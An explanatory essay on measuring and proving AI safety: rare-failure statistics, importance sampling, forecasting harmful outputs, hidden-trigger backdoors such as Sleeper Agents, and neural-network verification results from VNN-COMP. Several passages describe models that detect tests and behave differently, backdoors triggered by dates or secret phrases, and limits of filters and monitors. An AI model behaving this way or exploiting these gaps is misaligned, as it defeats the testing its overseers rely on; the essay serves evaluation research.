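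There is now strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes, including serious ones, than human drivers on the streets where the cars operate. The evidence does not yet show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, or how they would perform on very different roads. Most of it came from carrying passengers, so Waymo did not have it when deciding to start the service. Waymo uses a separate assessment to decide whether each new version is ready.

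### Small failure rates and large numbers of users

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent one query a week and one query in a million led to a failure, there would be 1,200 failures a week.

A million clean runs would not establish even that rate, because they only show that the failure rate is below about three in a million, or 3,600 failures a week. In general, after n clean runs, N uses could produce an average of up to about 3N/n failures. To show that the average is below one, a tester therefore needs about three times as many clean runs as there will be uses, or 3.6 billion runs for one week of this traffic. The real requirement would be higher, because most people who use a chatbot send more than one query a week.

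Some failures are more serious than others, so developers need a separate limit on the rate of each kind. The most serious kinds need the lowest limits and therefore the longest tests.

### What the calculation assumes

All these limits assume the runs are independent draws. Suppose a tester writes 30 requests and rewords each one 100 times to produce 3,000 prompts. If the system treats all versions of a request alike, the test contains only 30 independent runs. A clean result then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of nearly one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

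The test inputs must also come from the deployment distribution. Suppose a fraction w of real inputs are of a kind that the test never includes. The system could fail on all of them, so the upper limit on its failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n + w. If w is 1%, the limit stays above 1% however many clean runs there are. New users or new uses can create such a gap, and so can a model that detects tests and behaves differently in them. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use reliability measured in one environment to predict reliability in another. Their example is operating systems, which are much more reliable at some sites than at others.

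Someone or something must also recognise each failure. If a judge misses half of all failures at random, the true upper limit is 6/n instead of 3/n, and doubling the number of runs brings it back to 3/n. More runs do not help if the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, such as a false statement that sounds plausible. Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. Even car crashes require judgement. The insurance institute's researchers read reports of 736 crashes on public roads and decided that only 22% were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. They consider reviewing reports this way unsustainable as fleets grow.

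The calculation also requires that the system stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's observation that Kalra and Paddock's argument assumes no change in either the car or the way people use it. Strictly, a developer who fixes a fault has to restart the count of clean runs, because the fix may have introduced a worse one. Most fixes probably don't, but a developer who keeps the old count for that reason is relying on a prior about the development process. Waymo combines miles driven by many software versions because each version alone has too few. Its record therefore describes the service so far, and applies to the latest version only if recent changes have not made the driving less safe.

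The rule of three gives little protection against people who search for failures. If one random query in a million fails, someone who sends a million has a 63% chance of causing at least one failure. A person who learns from each attempt may need far fewer. Once someone publishes a prompt that reliably causes the failure, others can reuse it, and the original rate no longer matters. The backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe are the extreme case.

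A tester can instead treat each attacker as one run. If 300 people chosen at random from the potential attackers each spend a week trying to break the system and all fail, the 95% upper limit on the share of potential attackers who would succeed in a week is about 1%. This limit holds only while attackers have the same skills and tools as the people in the test, and even one successful attacker may cause serious harm.

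## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

After n clean runs, a tester knows that the failure rate is probably below about 3/n, but not how far below. In a test of 65,536 inputs, a system that fails once in ten billion runs and one that fails once in 10²⁰ runs will both almost certainly show no failures. With a billion uses a day, the first would fail about every ten days and the second about once in 270 million years. *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025) uses the term "low probability estimation" for the task of telling such systems apart. This task requires information beyond a count of failures, such as a good guess about which inputs are dangerous, or the probabilities and activations that a model computes on the way to its output.

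### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* means drawing inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the distribution of interest, and q(x) its probability in the distribution that the tester uses instead. Then

*failure rate = the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of F(x) · p(x)/q(x),*

where F(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not.

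Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a certain word, which appears in one prompt in a million. A tester runs 1,000 prompts and puts the word into half of them, so about 500 fail:

*weight of each failure = 0.000001 / 0.5 = 0.000002*

*estimate = 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.000001*

The random error in this estimate is about 3%. Plain sampling would need about a billion runs to do as well.

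This works because the tester knew which word to add. Suppose the model also fails on another word, equally common in real prompts, but the tester's distribution happens to make that word rarer, at one test prompt in a billion. The formula is still correct on average. But in all but about one in a million tests of this size, the other word never appears, and the estimate is half the true rate. In the remaining case, a single failure has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to 100%. The other word increases the variance of the estimate about a billionfold, and the tester usually gets no warning, because the failures that do appear produce consistent estimates. If the tester's distribution omits the other word, no number of runs will correct the estimate.

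### Small language models with known failure rates

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on three transformers, with one, two and four layers, that were small enough for them to measure the true rates by brute force. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used cases where the model's top choice for the next token was a particular token chosen at random.

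They defined eight kinds of input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, and English or Spanish words, and drew each token independently of the others. For each model and each kind of input, they ran 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs and counted how often each token was the model's top-ranked output. They selected up to 256 tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,536 runs.

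One importance sampling method samples input tokens more often the more they raise the target's score on average. It considers each token separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination. The other takes a random walk through the possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score.

Wu and Hilton compared these with *activation extrapolation*, which records the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates how often they would reach the range that produces the target, without searching for failing inputs. A simple version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. A more elaborate one, *quadratic logit decomposition*, splits the final activations from each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial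 ones, and sorting makes it possible to count those that produce the target without checking each one. The estimate is unbiased if the two parts vary independently, but in a real model they may not.

They scored each estimate by r − ln r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, and an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. The average scores were:

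| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token (equivalent to plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens considered separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average at every size. The random walk's lead was clearest on the largest model, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models depending more on combinations of tokens. But none of the methods was accurate. A method whose estimates were always 11 times too high, or always about a quarter of the true rate, would score about 1.5.

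A tester could not expect even these scores, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates of other tokens. They needed some adjustment because their scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, using a scoring rule that accepts zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because the search had found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

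Parulekar and Liu also tried *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the last of nine stages that each have a one-in-ten chance of following from the stage before. They fitted a probability distribution to the model's final activations and drew many points from it. For each point, they calculated how far the target token's score fell short of the highest score. They discarded the points with the largest shortfalls, replaced them with copies of the others, and moved the copies at random without letting their shortfalls rise above the cutoff. They repeated this until the points produced the target, then multiplied the fractions of points that had survived each stage.

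Judged by squared error on a logarithmic scale, a common measure, this method was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition on all three models. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when the measure penalised underestimates much more than overestimates, because it mostly overestimates. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous system might prefer overestimates, although too many false alarms would waste investigators' time.

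Multilevel splitting severely underestimated some rates because its fitted distribution did not match the real activations well at the extremes, and some of the points it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. The comparison is also uncertain for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its "true" rate has a random error of nearly 50%. The results cover only models with up to four layers, inputs made of unrelated tokens, and failures that consist of a single token. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than guarantees.

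### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A larger model that generates text by random sampling might refuse a dangerous request 9,999 times and comply on the next attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a given query produces the harmful behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A researcher can calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the model's next-token probabilities, so a query can help estimate the risk of failure even if it has never caused one.

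The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries tends to rise as the set grows. To predict how fast, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

*ψ = −log(−log p),*

and let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a higher score. They assume that for the riskiest queries

*log S(ψ) = aψ + b,*

where a and b are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. The assumption comes from *extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, such as the highest flood in a century. Under fairly general conditions, the top end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and a straight line on this scale corresponds to one of them, the *Gumbel distribution*.

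For example, suppose the tenth riskiest of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of queries. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60.

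Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For two Claude models and their base models, they used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000.

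The average forecast was still wrong by a factor of about 50, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A bell curve fitted to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the ten highest scores. A bell curve mostly reflects typical queries, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

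Looking only at the riskiest query can also understate the danger. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 86%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data and also forecast the combined risk. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries for up to 500,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. Their forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query would produce the term in more than half of its answers. They also tested whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose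 power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall. The average error was 14 points when no instruction in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose such an answer, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

The longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would cover a million times as many. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend that far, but checking would be prohibitively expensive. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, so the experiments do not show what would happen if users changed their requests after seeing how the model responded.

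### Bounds on the answers to a single prompt

All of these methods give estimates, which may be too low by an unknown amount. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, instead calculate bounds on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The randomness comes only from the model's choice of tokens, so the bounds do not show how often users will send a dangerous prompt.

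A model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the token probabilities along its path. If a program finds some harmful answers and adds up their probabilities, the total is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful answer, because any answers it missed would only add to it. The bound holds as long as the checker that labels answers as harmful is right. To find harmful answers quickly, the program first compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless examples, then explores the branches whose activations most resemble the harmful ones. If it chooses branches poorly, the bound is still valid but less useful, because it may be far below the true probability.

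The upper limit comes from ordinary sampling, with the same kind of calculation as the rule of three, and forms part of a 95% confidence interval. The table gives some of the results for Microsoft's Phi-4 and two of Meta's Llama models, when the models could choose from the ten likeliest tokens at each step:

| Model and request | Harmful share of sampled answers | Certain lower bound | Upper limit |
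|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 2×10⁻¹⁴ | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 0 | 4×10⁻⁷ | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software for hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 4.7% | 5×10⁻¹⁶ | 16% |

These limits are very far apart, partly because Nazeri and colleagues allowed each method only about 1,000 tokens of generated text. A tester would get an upper limit of 26% from about 12 answers with no failures. The lower bound can be extremely loose too. In the Wi-Fi example, harmful answers were common enough to appear in a small sample, yet the guaranteed lower bound was about 14 orders of magnitude below the sampled rate. The search had found only a few harmful answers, each very unlikely, and most of the probability was spread over answers it had not reached.

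The bound is also only as meaningful as the checker's labels. In the Wi-Fi test, the checker labelled an answer harmful if it named any of three software tools, even if the answer also warned against hacking.

A positive lower bound shows that a model is not perfectly safe, and developers can use the harmful answers found by the search to retrain it. In one experiment, the search found an unlikely opening token after which the model gave a harmful answer. But a claim of safety requires an upper bound, which here still depends on sampling. In principle, the tree could also provide a guaranteed upper bound. If known harmless answers have a total probability of 99%, harmful ones can have at most 1%. This might work for a model that nearly always gives one of a few short refusals, but long answers can take so many forms that a search is unlikely to find enough of them.

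### Hidden triggers

All these methods have difficulty with a model that behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret phrase. If the phrase is five tokens long and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a random five-token prompt matches it with probability 10⁻²⁵. A tester who ran a billion random prompts a second would need about 300 million years, on average, to find it.

Extrapolation would not reveal the trigger any sooner. Like the earlier network that failed on a single image, the model could match one without a trigger on every other prompt, so forecasts based on those prompts would be identical for the two models. A smooth curve fitted to the riskiest ordinary prompts cannot predict a jump in risk that none of them approaches.

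If each correct token makes the harmful output slightly more likely, a search can find the trigger phrase one token at a time, in at most 5 × 100,000 = 500,000 runs. But a model might respond only to the complete phrase, and someone planting a trigger can ensure this, as the cryptographic backdoors described earlier show. Importance sampling would then almost certainly estimate the probability of failure as zero.

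However, a probability can sometimes be estimated without finding an example. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen output is not feasible, but treating the bits as random gives an estimated probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output. Someone who could recognise a trigger mechanism in a model's weights might estimate its probability in a similar way. Quadratic logit decomposition and multilevel splitting cannot do this if the mechanism is in the earlier layers. They use only the final activations from ordinary inputs and the step that turns those activations into tokens, and both of these would be the same in a model without the trigger.

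A trigger can be an ordinary detail, such as the year, instead of a secret phrase. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with security flaws when it said 2024. A tester who thought of changing the date could find that trigger in a few runs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a harder case, in which a capable model behaves well until its input contains strong enough evidence that the year is 2032. Changing the date on a newspaper article might not trigger the failure, because the model could detect that the rest of the article doesn't fit the new date.

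Hilton suggests generating articles with random presidents, events and other details, so that at least a few might convince the model. The tester would estimate how often the harmful behaviour occurs across the whole set, without having to identify the convincing articles. By examining the model's internals, the tester might find, for example, that the behaviour requires three particular neurons to be active together. If each were active for one article in a thousand, independently of the others, the estimate would be one in a billion, even if no one had seen all three active at once. No one has yet shown that this works on a large language model.

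Even an accurate estimate can be hard to interpret, because someone who knows the phrase can still trigger behaviour that is very unlikely on random prompts. Wu and Hilton propose testing for behaviour so extreme that a model would never produce it by accident. Even a tiny probability would then be a reason for concern, but the estimator would have to return almost zero for every safe model. Quadratic logit decomposition would be a poor choice, since it overestimates most when the true rate is lowest.

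## Proving properties of a network for all inputs

A proof that covers every input in a domain also covers any hidden trigger in it, however rare. To see how a finite calculation can do this, consider the network

*y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.*

The output is the distance of x from zero, so its true range is 0 to 1. A verifier can estimate this range by *interval propagation*, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers and so covers infinitely many values of x in one short calculation. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2.

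The verifier proves that y is at most 3, but it cannot settle whether y is at most 1.5. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The verifier cannot rule this out because an interval does not record that both ReLUs depend on the same input. Splitting the domain at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is at least 0, the second ReLU returns 0 and the sum lies between 0 and 1. If x is at most 0, the first ReLU returns 0 and the sum has the same bounds. The two cases cover the whole domain, so they give the exact range of y, which is 0 to 1.

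The method extends to networks of any size. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, the verifier uses the top of each input's range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. This takes little more computation than running the network. But the method loses more information at each layer about which values depend on each other, so in deep networks the ranges often become too wide to prove anything.

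### Linear bounds

*Bound propagation* is the general name for computing, layer by layer, a range that contains every value the network can take. Many verifiers keep track of the inputs by using straight lines as bounds. If the number z entering a ReLU can lie anywhere from l to u, with l negative and u positive, then

*αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)*

for any α between 0 and 1. In the example, l is −1 and u is 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these, the x terms cancel and leave y ≤ 1. This is the exact upper limit, and it required no splitting.

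The lower limit depends on α. Setting α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second proves only that y ≥ x, so y could be as low as −1. Using the same α for both proves that y ≥ 0, which is the exact limit. Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so the verifier can try many and keep the tightest.

Even the best lines can leave a gap. The network

*y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x)*

always returns 0. For x between −1 and 1, intervals give a range of −2 to 2, and the best linear bounds of this kind give −1 to 1. The upper line for ReLU(x) passes through ½ at x = 0, where the true value is 0. Splitting at zero removes the gap, because each ReLU is then a straight line on either side.

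### Splitting into cases

*Branch and bound* combines these steps. The verifier computes bounds for the whole domain and stops if they prove the claim. Otherwise it splits the domain in two and repeats the process on each part. It can split by dividing an input's range, or by treating one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other. It also searches for counterexamples, usually by changing an input in small steps that bring the output closer to violating the claim. For a ReLU network this procedure can be complete, because a linear program can decide any case in which the state of every ReLU is fixed.

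A ReLU is undecided if the number entering it could be positive or negative. With k undecided ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ cases, and sometimes the method needs that many. Suppose a network contains k copies of the second example, each with its own input, and adds up their outputs. The total is always 0, but the verifier's upper limit rises by 1 for each copy whose input it has not split. To prove that the total is at most ½, the verifier must split all k inputs in every branch. With 30 copies, that is more than a billion cases.

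Someone who noticed that the copies share no inputs could prove each one separately, in 60 cases altogether. Verifiers also use shortcuts. Some add inequalities that rule out many combinations of ReLU states at once, and others learn from failed branches, as SAT solvers do. But the problem is NP-complete, so it is unlikely that any verifier can always find a shortcut.

### The 2026 verification competition

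Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,618 problems. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A tool must either prove that the specification holds for every input in the domain or find an input that violates it. It gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time.

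The problems come in 30 sets. The organisers scale the points so that the best tool on each set scores 100. A set of 18 problems about one large image network therefore counts as much as a set of 1,080 about sentences. The organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented machines of equal cost.

α,β-CROWN, from a team led by researchers at the University of Illinois, won in 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) that it also won in 2025, against six other tools. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lower lines, which it optimises, and the β to how it includes the conditions from each split in the bounds. In 2026 it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, and all 245 in a second track of less widely supported sets. In the main track it produced 1,982 proofs and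 1,182 counterexamples, so more than a third of the specifications it settled there were false.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how much the more elaborate methods contribute. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. On the aircraft networks it proved 54 properties, compared with the winner's 139. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which may explain some of the difference.

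The second-place tool, vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems in the main track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak developed it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The tool mostly combines known techniques, although they think its branch-and-bound solver may be new. Bak and the developers of several other entries are among the report's authors.

Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track, but this does not prove that its code is sound. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the organisers will usually notice only if another tool finds a counterexample. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, so that users would no longer have to trust the verifier's code.

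The table shows the winner's results on some of the sets:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Encoded 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 45 | 80% |
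| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Image generators | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

Some of the aircraft problems took days when Katz and colleagues first tried them, and others never finished. Three tools have now settled all 186 with a time limit of under two minutes per problem, and found that 47 of the properties are false. Four tools also settled every problem whose network encodes a 3SAT formula, but these formulas are random and have at most 100 variables.

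The percentages can mislead. For traffic signs, all 36 of the winner's answers were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. For the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers and the vision transformers, the proposers removed problems that a simple method could already prove, so the winner could probably settle a higher share of all such properties.

The tool ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties hold, but for dozens of them, no other tool confirmed the answer. The proposers of this problem set had removed every problem for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the set may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT received ten penalties on other sets, so some of its 200 answers may be wrong. These answers still counted in full, and they account for most of the gap between the winner's score and a perfect score.

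A few entries do not aim for proof in every case. SobolBox samples and optimises the outputs, and its developer describes its positive answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Two other tools include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The winner settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters, but fewer than two thirds of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. The number of parameters mainly determines how long it takes to compute one set of bounds. How hard a proof is depends more on how many cases the verifier has to consider.

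The difficulty of a proof depends heavily on the input domain. All 18 VGG-16 problems concern the same network, but the permitted changes range from a single pixel to the whole image. The winner proved 15 of them in 9 to 26 seconds each, but needed more than 17 minutes for each of the other three. If only a few inputs can change, most ReLUs stay in the same state throughout the domain, so the verifier has few ReLUs to split into separate cases.

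Having few inputs also helps. Five tools settled every property in a set of networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters, though many of those parameters are zeros that the set's proposer added to fit the networks into a standard format. The property being proved can matter even more. Another set concerns the stability of a small drone's controller, a network with only 275 parameters according to Ladner and colleagues. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of its properties, while four tools proved at least 15 of the 18 properties of the much larger VGG-16.

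Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program Relusplitter rewrites a network to leave more of its ReLUs undecided without changing its outputs. The winner settled all 120 problems in a set that included such networks, while PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 78%.

Training has a large effect too. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, used methods designed to make networks easier to verify. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. These are the results for the four networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, which have ten categories:

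| Network | Largest change to each pixel value | Accuracy | Images with a proof | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 658 |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 1,433 |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 134 |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 132 |

Verification timed out much less often for the larger changes, even though each domain was bigger. Kaulen had trained the networks tested on larger changes to withstand them, which probably left fewer ReLUs undecided, but those networks were also much less accurate. Among the networks trained on small changes, the wide one had more than twice as many timeouts, while size made almost no difference for the others.

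### Transformers

Transformers are difficult mainly because of attention. For each token, an attention layer calculates a score for every token it could draw on, converts the scores to weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. With K tokens and scores s₁ to s_K, the softmax function gives token j the weight

*aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_K)).*

Raising one attention score lowers all the other attention weights, so a verifier that bounds each weight separately loses a lot of information. The scores are products of two quantities that both depend on the input, which makes them harder to bound than sums with fixed weights.

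In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026) solve one part of this problem exactly. Suppose the verifier has found a range for each score and must find the lowest possible value of c₁a₁ + … + c_Ka_K, where the numbers c describe how much each token contributes to the final result. If all scores but one are fixed, this average only rises, only falls or stays constant as the remaining score increases. The minimum can therefore be found with every score at one end of its range, which leaves 2ᴷ combinations to check.

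Most of these are unnecessary, because a weighted average is lowest when the smallest values get the most weight and the largest get the least. So the verifier can sort the tokens by c, set the first m scores as high as possible and the rest as low as possible, and try every m from 0 to K.

For example, let c be 1, 2 and 6, and let each exp(s) lie between 1 and 3. The four candidates are:

*(1 + 2 + 6)/3 = 3*

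*(3 + 2 + 6)/5 = 2.2*

*(3 + 6 + 6)/7 ≈ 2.14*

*(3 + 6 + 18)/9 = 3*

The exact minimum is about 2.14. For 128 tokens, the verifier has to check only 129 candidates instead of about 3×10³⁸. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can give a better bound using only c and the separate ranges. A tighter bound has to use the connections between scores, or between the scores and the values that the layer averages.

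They tested the method on small image classifiers. In one experiment, a model with 16 tokens distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, and every pixel could change by up to 0.03, where pixel values normally range from 0 to 1. An established method based on linear bounds certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images, and the new method certified 77.8%. With all ten digits, the shares were only 0.1% for the established method and 1.2% for the new one.

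Their largest models had a complete transformer block, in which other layers follow the attention. One such model, with a single block, 32 numbers per token and four attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel), classified 70.8% of images of clothing correctly. With changes of up to 0.02, combining the old and new methods raised the share of images that were both correct and certified from 5.6% to 14.0%. Language models stack dozens of much larger blocks, and each block can loosen the bounds.

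The competition's vision transformers also differ greatly from ordinary models. They have only two or three layers, and the proposers replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. Their accuracy is only about 60%, and the properties allow each pixel value to change by at most 1/255 of its range. The language model in the earlier counting example uses 10¹¹ parameters per token, more than a million times as many as these models have. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify, but nothing else about language models suggests they would be easier.

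### What certificates for language models cover

Some researchers offer certificates for large language models, but these certificates do not cover everything the model computes. Rezazadeh and Davoodi point out that they apply to software around the model, to distributions of prompts, or to the recorded steps of a run.

Erase-and-Check, an example of software around the model, protects against an attacker who adds a limited number of tokens to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. In the simplest version, the attacker may add up to 20 tokens at the end. The software runs the filter on the whole prompt and on the 20 shorter versions made by removing one to 20 tokens from the end, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. One of these versions is the original request, so the attack fails if the filter would have caught that request.

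This guarantee holds for every possible addition of that length, and nobody has to analyse the filter's weights. But it does not cover reworded requests or harmful requests that the filter misses even without an addition. The extra checks can also block more harmless prompts. If the attacker could insert three tokens anywhere in a prompt, the filter would have to check more than 160,000 shorter versions of a 100-token prompt.

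Certificates for a distribution of prompts give a statistical bound on how often a model fails on prompts drawn from that distribution, so they depend on the same assumptions as the sampling methods described earlier. Runtime monitors such as AgentSpec check an agent's actions against explicit rules while it runs, and could, for instance, stop it from deleting a file without permission. If the monitor works correctly and the agent cannot bypass it, those rules hold however the model behaves. The monitor does not protect against harms that no rule covers.

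The competition's sentence classifiers show how a proof about language can cover less than it seems to. The proposers took sentences from a collection of questions about whether a chatbot is human and a collection of medical queries. They produced variants of each sentence with the same meaning and used a language model to convert the variants to lists of 30 numbers. They then drew the smallest box containing those lists and asked whether a small network classifies every point in it correctly.

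The winner proved 418 of these 1,080 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model that turns sentences into numbers. A new paraphrase might also fall outside the box, and a counterexample may be a point in the box that corresponds to no sentence.

### Robustness is not safety

Many of the competition's problems concern *local robustness*, meaning that a network's answer does not change when its input changes slightly. Robustness does not guarantee that the answer is correct, since a network that labels every image "cat" is perfectly robust. Even when the label is correct, a proof of local robustness applies only to images very similar to one that someone has chosen.

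For Kaulen's most successful network, the verifier produced proofs for 66% of the 10,000 test images. Each proof covers about 5³⁰⁷², or 10²¹⁴⁷, images, because each of the 3,072 pixel values can change by up to two units in either direction. But all the proofs together cover less than one in 10⁵²⁰⁰ of the possible images of that size. The chance that a similar proof exists for a new photograph is also about 66%, provided it resembles the test images, but that chance is estimated from a sample rather than proved.

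Some specifications do cover a whole domain. For several control tasks, the competition includes properties that must hold in every state within fixed limits, and the winner settled all 12 of these problems. The inputs in these tasks are a few physical quantities, and engineers can define a safe state.

Specifying what should be true of an image or a text is much harder, and researchers sometimes use another network to do it. In the set of image generators, the generator must draw a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula can measure the distance in a picture, so the specification uses a second network to estimate it. A proof then shows that the estimate is close to the requested distance, but a person looking at the picture might still judge the distance differently.

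A developer could in principle specify honesty or harmlessness for a language model in the same way, using a second model to judge its answers. Even a complete proof would establish only that the judge accepts every answer. A network could therefore satisfy the specification while giving dishonest or harmful answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

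A valid proof can also fail because computers round numbers, as in the earlier example where 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ came out as 0. Suppose part of a network adds 2⁵³ to an input between 0.1 and 1 and then subtracts 2⁵³. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic can prove that the result is at least 0.1, but a computer that rounds the same way as in that example returns 0.

Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but Szász and colleagues deliberately built networks that exploit rounding. Rounding can also make the verifier's own calculations wrong. If the verifier computes a margin of 0.0000001 but its rounding errors could add up to more than that, the true margin may be negative.

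A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. To cover the deployed network too, the bounds must allow for rounding in every order of operations the hardware might use, or the developer must fix the order. These precautions widen the bounds, and not all verifiers include them. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, not a GPU. Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove their theorems for real numbers but computed their main results with ordinary rounded arithmetic.

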